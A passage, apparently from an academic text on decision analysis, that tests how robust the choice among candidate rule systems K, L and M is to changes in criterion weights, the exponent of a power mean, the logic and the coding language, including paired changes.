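The table shows the results. We suppose that a weaker logic raises every candidate's coherence to 1. We also suppose that a coding language with a richer vocabulary raises K's simplicity to 0.35 and L's to 0.55 but leaves M's at 0.90.

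| What we vary | Result |
|---|---|
| Fidelity weight, with the rest shared equally | L wins from 0.52 to 0.71, M below and K above |
| Exponent | L wins below 0.60, K above |
| Logic | L still wins, by 0.73 to K's 0.70 |
| Coding language | K wins, by 0.710 to L's 0.705 |

Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several weight settings in their model give the same set of best states, so does every weighted average of them. The same reasoning applies to a power mean with a fixed exponent, because the sum inside it depends linearly on the weights. Suppose we are sure only that fidelity deserves a weight between 0.55 and 0.65, and that neither of the remaining two criteria deserves more than twice the other's weight. We need to test only the four extreme combinations. L wins under the geometric mean in all four, so it wins for every set of weights in that range.

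Testing one change at a time can miss combinations that alter the result. Moving the exponent from 0 to 0.5 leaves L in first place, and so does adopting the weaker logic. If we do both, K wins by 0.76 to 0.74, because the weaker logic lowers the exponent at which K overtakes L from 0.60 to about 0.26. Pairs of changes are therefore worth testing too, starting with those that bring the candidates closest together.

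If changing a decision changes the winner, the designer needs to defend that decision, though the change doesn't show that the original choice was wrong. The case for L is fairly robust to changes in the weights but much less robust to a change of coding language, so a designer who recommends L should explain why the original vocabulary is right for the people who will have to read the rules.
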